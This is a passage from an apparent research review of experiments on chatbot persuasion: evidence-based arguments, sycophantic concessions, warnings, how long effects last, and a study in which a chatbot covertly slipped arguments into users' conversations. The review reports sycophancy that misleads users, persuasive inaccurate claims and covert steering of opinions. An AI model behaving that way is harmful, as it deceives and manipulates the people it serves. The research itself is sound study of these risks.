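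GPT-4o often shifted its position after ordinary argument. In the debate about community service, one participant said they had started volunteering only to meet a school requirement but came to love it. GPT-4o, whose task was to oppose the requirement, conceded that the story showed how a requirement can lead to a passion. According to a classifier, about 40 percent of messages containing reasoning, an emotional appeal or a personal story preceded a shift in the model's position.

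Theories of persuasion make different predictions about how such concessions affect someone with a firm view. Suppose a person starts at 95 and a chatbot argues for position 0 in three rounds. Under weighted averaging with a weight of 0.1, she moves 26 points. If the chatbot retreats to 25 in the second round and 50 in the third, she moves only 18. Under the illustrative formula for social judgment theory, she moves about 5 points if the chatbot stays at 0 and about 15 if it retreats, because she can tolerate the milder positions. Jiang and colleagues did not randomly vary how far the chatbot gave way, so their experiment can't show which prediction is right.

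A chatbot's concessions can also mislead a user about how good her case is. Suppose a chatbot ends up agreeing with 90 percent of users who are right and 80 percent of those who are wrong. Its agreement is then almost no evidence that a user is right. If she starts out 80 percent sure, its agreement should raise her confidence to only 82 percent, while continued disagreement should lower it to 67 percent. But if she takes the chatbot for an independent judge that agrees with 80 percent of people who are right and 20 percent of people who are wrong, its agreement will raise her confidence to 94 percent.

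Conlon and Schwardmann argue that users allow for the usual amount of sycophancy, so they are misled only when a chatbot is more sycophantic than that. Other evidence suggests that many people allow for too little. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' experiment noticed that the chatbot had moved closer to their position, but underestimated how far. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people saw chatbots that validated their views as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased.

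*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that when a chatbot's replies only confirm what someone already suspects, she can become more certain of a false hypothesis without getting closer to the truth, even if she reasons correctly from those replies. In an accompanying experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, and its default replies had much the same effect as evidence chosen to confirm their guesses. Participants had only just formed these guesses, whereas a person with a firm political view may already be so certain that further agreement adds little.

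## Why does a conversation move people, and what blocks it?

A conversation with a chatbot could change someone's mind for several reasons. The chatbot gives her evidence, answers her objections, fits its replies to what she wrote and makes her think about her own view. It also isn't human, which may affect how willing she is to listen. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by removing or changing one feature of the conversation at a time, but few have checked whether the same features matter for people with extreme views.

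### Evidence

In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people had one of eight versions of a debunking dialogue with GPT-4. In one version, people knew that the AI aimed to change their minds, and in another the researchers asked them to debate the AI. In others, the AI kept its answers short or offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Conspiracy beliefs fell in all of these versions. The only version that failed was one in which the AI tried to persuade people without presenting any evidence against their theory. With roughly 160 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small effect in that version, but probably not one as large as the 12 to 17 points in the 2024 experiments.

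Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's evidence and reasoning, but people often misjudge why they changed their minds. The failure of the version without evidence is stronger support for that explanation. The participants held conspiracy beliefs, so the result applies to people who already lean towards a false claim, not only to the undecided. The effects were larger among people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view.

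Evidence also seems to matter for political attitudes. In their 2025 experiments on 707 British issues, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the chatbot one of eight instructions for each conversation. Telling it to provide facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which had changed attitudes in earlier research, did worse than the simple instruction.

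The researchers also counted the claims that someone could fact-check. Instructions that led the models to make more of these claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The correlation was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain.

People who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the averages were 26.5 and 15.9. People who already agreed had less room to move, which could explain much of this difference. The comparison also groups someone who starts at 45 with someone who starts at 5, so it can't show whether extreme opponents moved as far as mild ones.

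### Speed and length

If chatbots persuade people by giving them a lot of information, they should be less persuasive when their messages are shorter and slower. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their 2026 contest between AI and expert persuaders. They limited some of the AI's messages to about the length and speed that elite debaters had managed. They also coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written instead.

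| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 5 | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

The restrictions removed the AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). People also rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned about 12 points less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much.

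Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted the size of the persuasive effect very closely. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies an increase from about 3 to about 5. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive, so something else the debaters did must also have persuaded people.

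Hackenburg and colleagues changed speed and length together, so their experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered more. The researchers raise the possibility that long, instant replies give people less opportunity to think of objections. If so, part of the AI's advantage came from overwhelming people rather than informing them.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who initially agreed less. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, although people who already agreed had less room to move. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. These percentages don't show how many strong opponents changed sides, because a mild opponent has to move much less to cross the midpoint.

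### Do the facts have to be true?

In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was most persuasive when instructed to use information, but 62 percent of its claims were accurate then, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues had predicted would be most persuasive, the chatbot made about 22 claims on average, and 30 percent were inaccurate. The averages across all conversations were 5.6 claims and 16 percent inaccurate.

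One explanation is that false claims persuade better because they can be more dramatic than true ones. Another is that a model trying to produce many facts runs out of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the second explanation when they told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make information up. It was no more persuasive than when told to use real information. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this is a weak test. Better evidence is that, among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive.

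Participants in the 2026 contest seldom noticed errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Someone who has followed an issue for years might notice more errors than the average participant, but this correlation covers all participants together. False claims aren't necessary for a large effect. In the sample of conversations that a professional checked for the 2024 conspiracy experiments, nearly every claim was true.

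### Interaction and tailoring

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some people read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI model and others have a conversation with the same model. The conversation was more persuasive than the message by about 3 points (41 percent) for GPT-4o and about 3.6 points (52 percent) for GPT-4.5.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They ran two experiments in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial view in one of four ways, while control groups read or chatted about board games. One group read a generic message and another read a message adapted to their age, religion, party and other characteristics. A third had a six-turn conversation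 in which the chatbot argued directly. In the fourth group, the chatbot used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change.

Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points, and the first three approaches worked about equally well. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest and had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. The chatbot in that version had instructions not to introduce new arguments, so this result also fits the idea that people need evidence.

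The British and American results may not conflict. If the British advantage of 41 to 52 percent applied to the American effect of 2.5 to 4 points, the difference would be only 1 to 2 points. Argyle and colleagues estimated that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could easily have missed it.

The two designs also tested different things. Argyle and colleagues checked that their conversations and single messages made much the same core arguments, and their participants spent a few minutes at most on either. The British conversations averaged nine minutes, so they probably gave people more information than 200 words could. At 0.3 points per claim, though, a gain of 3 points would take ten extra claims, and the average British conversation contained fewer than six. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than average, but some of the advantage could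 still have come from the interaction itself. Researchers could test this by having some people read a transcript of another person's conversation, which would give them the same information without letting them reply.

The models and topics also differed. GPT-4 was older than the two models in the British comparison. Immigration is one of the most familiar debates in American politics. For the first British conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate initial support to avoid ceiling and floor effects.

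Argyle and colleagues also looked separately at people who began with liberal, conservative and neutral positions, and found no approach significantly more persuasive than another within any group. Some groups had only about 50 people per approach, so modest differences would have been hard to detect. Because people were grouped by side rather than by how extreme their views were, the comparison can't show whether conversation helps more with someone who holds a firm view.

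Both teams found that tailoring added little. In the British experiments, it increased the effect by an average of 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The researchers gave some models the person's starting rating and reasons, and others also received or trained on details such as age and party. But a chatbot without this information could still respond to whatever the person wrote during the conversation. The comparison therefore shows that knowing about someone in advance adds little, but it doesn't measure how much it helps to address their reasons.

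Answering those reasons may help a good deal. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested dialogues about the Trump attack and the Kirk killing, which lowered belief much more than a list of checked facts did. A list can't respond to a believer's particular claim. Similarly, a counterargument against the wrong belief may not change the attitude it was meant to change. But the dialogues probably also contained more information than the list, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring either.

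### A partner that isn't human

People might accept arguments from an AI because they think it is knowledgeable and neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether debunking depends on this. In their experiment, 955 participants each named a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported belief. The dialogues still reduced conspiracy beliefs when people thought they were talking to a human. An earlier version, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, describes this supposed human as an expert. That label may have restored some of the authority the chatbot lost by not being presented as an AI, so the result doesn't mean that the source is irrelevant.

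*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which the AI label did make a difference. People discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against their initial position. Some thought their partner was a chatbot, and others thought it was another participant. Those who thought it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

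In pilot studies, people rated an AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed. Tomaino concludes that they saw little point in arguing with it. They may have been wrong to think an AI is harder to persuade, since GPT-4o's position moved more than people's did in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

Few people feel strongly about when to exercise, so these results may not extend to views that people are used to defending. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes research by Tormala and Lu that comes closer to testing such views. People were more receptive to messages against their own stance when they thought an AI had written them. They considered an AI better informed and less biased than a person, and less intent on persuading them.

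However, arguing back doesn't always protect a view. In *Just the facts*, beliefs weakened even when the researchers asked people to debate the AI. People may be more willing to listen when they argue at a researcher's request than when they argue because they distrust the chatbot.

### Reflection without new facts

A conversation may change people's minds by making them examine their reasons. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* tested a chatbot that asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and what reservations they had, without offering any facts. Two other groups reflected on either their reasons or their reservations without a chatbot. Belief fell in all three groups, and the chatbot had no significant advantage over reflecting without one.

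This seems to contradict *Just the facts*, in which persuasion without evidence failed. But all the groups in the reflection study reflected on something, and the researchers had selected people who rated their belief from 6 to 9 out of 10, so regression to the mean could explain part of the fall. Belief in ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, fell by a similar amount after people reflected on their reservations. Reflection may have a small effect of its own, but this design can't show how large it is.

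The study left out the most extreme believers, those who rated their belief at 10. Among those it included, belief didn't fall significantly in people who said it was extremely important that their view was accurate, or in people with the strongest general tendency to see conspiracies. The researchers suspect that the first of these groups was more confident of being right. If so, asking people about their reservations may do little when they have none.

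### Distrust and warnings

People who trust AI less tend to change their minds less, as both the 2024 conspiracy experiments and the election experiments found. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) also links larger opinion changes to trust in language models, along with agreeableness, extraversion and enjoyment of thinking. But the debunking dialogue worked even for people who strongly distrusted AI, according to Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024).

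These comparisons can't show that distrust itself makes people harder to persuade, because people who distrust AI differ from others in many ways. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides a better test by changing what people thought of the chatbot. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

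Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that the model's training data favoured the other party's side. A stronger version added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points after the stronger warning, a 28 percent smaller drop. The share of participants who completely reversed their view was 34 percent without a warning and 22 percent after the stronger one. An even-handed warning that AI systems can be biased had almost no effect.

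The warning may have blocked more than 28 percent of the conversation's effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison had no comparison group that held an unrelated conversation, so some of the 1.20-point fall may have been regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent. If regression accounted for 0.2 points, the conversation's effect was 1.0 point, and the warning blocked about a third of it.

People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but weren't significantly more dismissive. This fits theories of motivated reasoning. The warning's effect didn't vary significantly with strength of partisanship, dislike of the other party, trust in AI or self-rated knowledge of the topic. But a strong partisan may have no firm opinion about trade deficits, so these results don't show how the warning affects people with strongly held attitudes.

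A warning can also work without mentioning a party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people in a few sentences that someone can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present information selectively. Their two experiments, with 3,208 Americans in total, covered housing policy and 15 other political questions, including the death penalty and same-sex marriage. The warning reduced attitude change by an estimated 48 percent, with an interval from 37 to 60, and didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI.

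The estimated reduction of one half is less certain than its interval implies. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the warning's effect in points instead of percentages, it came to 2.1 points. People without a warning had changed by 8.4 points on average, so that would be a reduction of only about a quarter. The warning worked by both methods, but the size of its effect depends on how the experiments and topics are weighted.

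Telling people which way the chatbot would argue added no significant protection. In *Just the facts*, people also changed their beliefs even though they knew the AI's aim. Suspecting that the evidence is one-sided may therefore protect people more than knowing the aim. Or warnings may work better for political attitudes, where both sides have reasonable arguments, than for false beliefs that a chatbot can refute with evidence. Orchinik and Rand caution that their result may not apply to conspiracy theories.

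A longer lesson had a similar effect in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026). People spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model being trained, which improved their knowledge of AI and made them less likely to be persuaded in realistic scenarios. But neither their measured knowledge nor their trust in AI predicted who was persuaded, so it isn't clear why the lesson worked.

Theories of persuasion differ on whether a warning protects people with extreme views more than others. Under weighted averaging, a warning that lowers the weight of a message from 0.2 by 28 percent also reduces movement by 28 percent, whatever the starting position. A person at 60 moves about 9 points towards a message at 0 instead of 12, and a person at 95 moves about 14 instead of 19. Aronson and colleagues' account predicts a larger proportional reduction at 95, because people can more easily dismiss a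 doubtful source when its position is far from their own. Orchinik and Rand had the chatbot argue against people on both sides and recorded how far from the midpoint they began, but they report only the warning's average effect. Comparing the effect at different starting positions would help decide between the two predictions.

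## Do the changes last, and do they occur in ordinary use of chatbots?

Most of the effects described so far come from ratings that people gave within minutes of a conversation they were paid to have. A change matters much less if it disappears by the following week, or if it happens only when people are paid to take part. Few researchers have followed up with participants later, and even fewer have observed people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

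### What remains after weeks or months

The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and expert persuaders. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people whose attitudes they had tried to change to rate the same policies again. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero.

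The same team had also tested whether persuasion leads to donations. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Part of the change may fade within weeks while a smaller part lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up their 2025 experiments on British policies after one month, 36 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained in one set of conversations and 42 percent in another. If the effect kept shrinking by about 60 percent a month, only 1 percent would be left after five months, but the longer study found about 14 percent left after a median of ten months. The two studies used different models, though, and the true figure in the longer one could be anywhere from 3 to 26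 percent.

This pattern fits the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people keep drifting back toward their initial opinion, if we assume the conversation moved that initial opinion by about 2 points.

Other studies cover different topics and shorter periods. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, tracked attitudes to selling kidneys over 18 weeks. In a pilot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, participants were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot argued to some participants that social media is good for mental health and gave the others both sides. The table compares these results with those of studies from earlier sections.

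| Study | Issue | Time since conversation | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheen, second study | Kidney sales or free trade | 1 week | 0.13 of 0.36 standard deviations; could be zero |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments | 2 weeks | No sign of fading, in about 50 people |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policies | 1 month | 36 to 42 percent |
| Walter | US support for Ukraine | 1 month | Still statistically significant |
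| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Each person's own conspiracy theory | 2 months | No sign of fading |
| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, pilot | Social media and mental health | 9 weeks | 0.03 of 0.17 standard deviations; could be zero |
| Sheen, first study | Kidney sales | 18 weeks | Gain of 0.32 points, from just under 0.6; could be zero compared with control |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policies | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |

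Conspiracy beliefs seem to have stayed weaker, while attitudes to policies moved back toward where they started. One possible reason is that a person who learns that a piece of evidence was wrong doesn't need to be told again, whereas her view of a policy depends on many considerations, and she may forget the chatbot's arguments. She also keeps encountering people and news reports that support her old view.

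The social media pilot gives slight support to this idea. Eight weeks after the researchers removed the chatbot's instructions, participants were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by about 0.1 standard deviations, a little over half the original effect. Their support for banning under-16s from social media had never changed significantly. But these are two of five questions, and the change in the belief about scientists had also mostly faded a week later.

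### Kidney markets and free trade

Sheen expected conversation to produce lasting change because it makes people think. According to the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s, attitudes last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments than when they have relied on superficial cues, such as the speaker's attractiveness. In a conversation, people have to put their reasons into words and answer objections.

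In the first study, 632 Americans rated "a society where individuals can buy and sell kidneys legally" from 1 to 9. Sheen chose the topic because economists support such a market far more than the public does. Four groups had a short conversation with GPT-3.5, which argued for legal sales. Depending on the group, it appealed to overall benefits, individual rights or emotion, or told a story. In one story, a woman needs a kidney, but a traveller willing to sell her one can't legally do so. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own view.

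Ratings rose by just under 0.6 points on average in the four chatbot groups, and no type of argument clearly did better than another. Compared with the control group, the effect was 0.42 standard deviations immediately, 0.26 after one week and 0.14 after seven weeks. The seven-week effect could be due to chance.

After 18 weeks, the people who had talked to the chatbot were still 0.32 points more favourable than at the start, while the control group was 0.04 points less favourable. These two changes did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.15). Sheen nevertheless concludes that conversational AI can produce long-term change, because the rise in the chatbot groups was statistically significant and the small fall in the control group wasn't. The claim that only stories still worked after seven weeks also relies on which effects were significant, not on a clear difference between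 them. Stories had an effect of 0.22 standard deviations and arguments about overall benefits had almost the same effect, 0.19, but only the effect of stories was significant, and only narrowly.

The data don't show that the effect disappeared either. With 267 people from the chatbot groups and 85 from the control group at the last follow-up, the study would probably have detected an effect that had stayed at 0.42, but would usually have missed one that had shrunk by half.

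The second study had 867 participants and used GPT-4o. Sheen added free trade because people were likely to have stronger and more developed views on it than on kidney sales, which most had probably never considered. The chatbot explained either why the participant's own party supported the policy or why the other party opposed it. Both approaches worked, and attitudes to free trade changed as much as those to kidney sales.

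The changes in attitudes to free trade and kidney sales also lasted about equally well. One week after talking to the chatbot, people were 0.25 standard deviations more favourable to free trade and 0.23 more favourable to kidney sales than before the conversation, compared with 0.27 for each immediately afterwards. However, the control group also became slightly more favourable during the week, and the remaining difference between the chatbot and control groups was not significant. Sheen asked participants how much they had thought about their topic before, but doesn't report whether those who had thought about it more changed less.

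People who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed slightly more after a week (a correlation of 0.12). How accurately they remembered an argument made no difference. A vivid memory could help a change to last, but people may also remember a conversation better because it changed their mind.

### Do strongly held views return faster?

Theories disagree about how long changes last in people with strong attitudes. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a person with low susceptibility moves less and also returns to their original view faster. Once the chatbot stops talking, a person with a susceptibility of 0.8 keeps 80 percent of the remaining change in each round, and has 64 percent of it left after two rounds. A person with a susceptibility of 0.4 has only 16 percent left. But the elaboration likelihood model suggests that people who care about an issue have more reason to think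 about the arguments, so if they do change their minds, the change should last longer.

None of the follow-ups in the table settles the question. Costello and colleagues' participants mostly believed their conspiracy theories firmly at the start, and their beliefs stayed weaker for two months, so firm beliefs don't always return to their original strength. But believers who attached extreme importance to their theory had changed much less in the first place, and we can learn little about them from an average for the whole group. Sheen compared kidney sales with free trade over only one week, and assumed rather than measured that people held firmer views on one of the topics.

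Sample size makes the question difficult to answer even in large experiments. The estimate of 1.9 points in the longest follow-up has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. For a tenth of the participants, such as those with the most extreme views, the margin would be nearly 5 points, so researchers could not tell whether that group had kept all of a 3-point change or lost it. A follow-up after a week or two, when more of the effect remains, would have a better chance of detecting it.

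Dropout is also a problem, since only 350 of the 632 participants in Sheen's first study answered after 18 weeks. Sheen writes that dropout was "biased toward those who already favored kidney markets" and infers that the study underestimated the effect, because supporters have less room to move. That would be right if supporters were more likely to stay, but if they were more likely to leave, the remaining participants had more room to move and the study may have overestimated the effect.

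About three in ten participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study didn't return for the follow-up. People who had talked to the AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human persuader, and the AI's advantage remained when the researchers allowed for possible differences between those who returned and those who didn't. Equal return rates make the comparison between groups more trustworthy, but we still don't know what happened to the attitudes of the people who left. If those with the firmest views found the study irritating and ignored the second invitation, the follow-up would mostly describe people with less firm views.

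Without a control group, a follow-up of people who start at an extreme can also miss fading entirely. Suppose people start at 90 on a scale where the average is 50, and a chatbot lowers their ratings by 12 points at first, but only 4 points of that effect remain two months later. If the retest correlation is 0.9 over ten minutes and 0.7 over two months, regression to the mean lowers their ratings by another 4 points at first and by 12 points at two months. Their ratings would be 16 points down both times, so the persuasion would appear not to have faded.

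### Eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped in arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot to study what happens when people use one for their own purposes. It could search the web, create images, write code and talk aloud, and people could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Those who stayed in the study were more Democratic than voters in general and more likely to have voted in 2024.

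Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot and received small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It was to bring up the subject only when a conversation had already turned to a related topic, such as jobs or taxes, and only in a sentence or two. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. All participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

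In the final survey, each person in one of the groups without the hidden instructions (632 people at the start) had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on basic income. Everyone else chatted about autumn. The researchers therefore ran both a standard persuasion experiment and a covert one on the same kind of people.

The hidden arguments reached fewer people than the researchers had planned. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. They then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. Basic income still came up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

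| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

Lack of exposure explains only part of this difference. If the instructions affected only people who saw at least one argument for the assigned side, the effect on those people was about 0.07 standard deviations (the average effect divided by the increase in the share of people who saw such an argument). That is still only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but their attitudes didn't change more. Weekly surveys also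 didn't show the effect building up over time.

The arguments may have been too short to persuade. The sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open one. When participants in the social media pilot had a reason to discuss the topic at length, similar hidden instructions had an effect of 0.17 standard deviations.

The effect may also have faded quickly. Among people who had a conversation where basic income could come up naturally in the 24 hours before the final survey, covert persuasion had an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. When the researchers widened the window to seven days, the effect was 0.06. This pattern is only suggestive, because people's own choice of topics determined who was in each group, but it is what one would expect if the effect of a passing remark fades within days.

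Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants rated basic income again immediately after it, whereas people in the covert group might have last seen an argument weeks earlier. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the effect of the open conversation lasted. If it faded as in the British studies, it would have been about 0.14 standard deviations after one month and 0.05 after ten. At one month, the effect of one open conversation would then still be about four times that of eight weeks of covert persuasion, down from ten times.

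People whom the chatbot covertly tried to persuade also rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. These differences were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. A company that wanted a larger persuasive effect would have to make the chatbot raise the subject more often or argue harder, and both would be easier to notice.

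### Starting position in the basic income experiment

The researchers also checked, in an unplanned analysis, whether people who started further from the midpoint changed less. An appendix figure shows the effects by starting position, measured as each person's average rating of basic income on the five-point scale before the experiment.

For covert persuasion, distance from the midpoint made no detectable difference. The effect fell by 0.007 standard deviations for each point of distance, with a margin of error of about 0.05. That margin is larger than the average effect, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether people with extreme views were as open to persuasion as moderates. At the ends of the scale, covert persuasion could have had no effect or twice the average effect.

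The open conversation had a large enough effect for a more useful comparison. Its effect was 0.078 standard deviations smaller for each point of distance from the midpoint, a difference that was only just statistically significant. If the average participant began one point from the midpoint, the effect would have been about 0.44 standard deviations at the midpoint and 0.28 at the ends. People at the ends would have moved about two-thirds as far as people in the middle. Weighted averaging with equal weights predicts that they would move further, because they began twice as far from the opposite end of the scale.

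But the difference was no longer significant without the people who began neutral, who were only about 7 percent of participants. The open conversation also had a larger effect on supporters of basic income (0.42) than on opponents (0.22), so which side people were on may have mattered more than how extreme they were. Covert persuasion showed the reverse pattern, with effects of 0.02 on supporters and 0.06 on opponents. The researchers link this to the chatbot raising arguments against basic income less often. Those arguments were harder to work into a conversation and often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits.

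### Why the researchers avoided a subject with firm opinions

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla chose basic income partly because people's views on it should have been easy to change. American politicians seldom discuss it, similar ideas have appealed to people in both parties, and many voters have probably not settled on a view. It also comes up naturally in conversations about work and money, and AI companies have a plausible motive to promote it as a response to job losses from AI. The researchers expect covert persuasion to have smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections.

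A chatbot would also have fewer openings to discuss such issues. On the researchers' platform, immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for economic problems. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each over eight weeks. At that rate, at most about one person in 40 would have raised abortion even once. A chatbot that waited for a natural opening would have little chance of reaching most people with firm views on abortion, even if they were as open to persuasion as anyone else.

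The experiment is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to deliver covert arguments than of how firm views respond to them. It also tested a restrained chatbot. A company could train a model to be more persuasive or have it favour certain sources in its searches. The company could also nudge people's views on many subjects at once, although outsiders who compared the chatbot's answers would then have more chances to notice.

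### Changing attitudes and prompting action

A political campaign may gain more from getting its supporters to act than from changing its opponents' minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 14,779 people in the UK. Models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and asylum seekers' right to work. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website.

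Compared with a neutral chat, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

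These correlations are very imprecise because there are so few versions to compare, and the true value in the first experiment could be as high as about 0.5. The results for the instruction to give facts about the issue are better evidence that effects on attitudes and on signing differ. In the first experiment, this instruction raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but had about the same effect on signing as they did. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points.

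Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported it. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, a ceiling effect doesn't explain this difference. These analyses were exploratory.

A chatbot can therefore influence people with firm views without changing those views. Someone who already strongly supports a cause may give it the same rating before and after a conversation, but sign a petition she would otherwise have ignored. An experiment that measured only attitudes would not detect this effect. Conversely, an opponent might become less hostile to a petition but still be far from signing it. Signing takes little effort, though, and the experiments don't show whether a chatbot could get people to do something more demanding.

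### Why chatbots may persuade less outside experiments

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots can persuade people but thinks getting their attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with about $100 with traditional campaign methods. The saving is modest because a campaign still has to pay to reach people, even though a chatbot's arguments cost very little to produce.

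Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that persuasion in studies has not translated into real-world persuasion. He argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if the models were as powerful as the experiments suggest, we should see the results. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI out-persuades professionals outside the laboratory, but stresses that it is hard to know how persuasive current models are.

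If attention is the main obstacle, persuasion should increase as people bring more of their political questions to chatbots. If experiments measure something that doesn't carry over to ordinary life, more exposure will make little difference. The basic income experiment offers some support for both readings. Most people saw the arguments rarely or never, as Simon's account would predict, but those who did see them changed little. However, the same chatbot users changed a good deal after one open conversation, so people outside the usual survey panels can be persuaded if they go through the whole argument.

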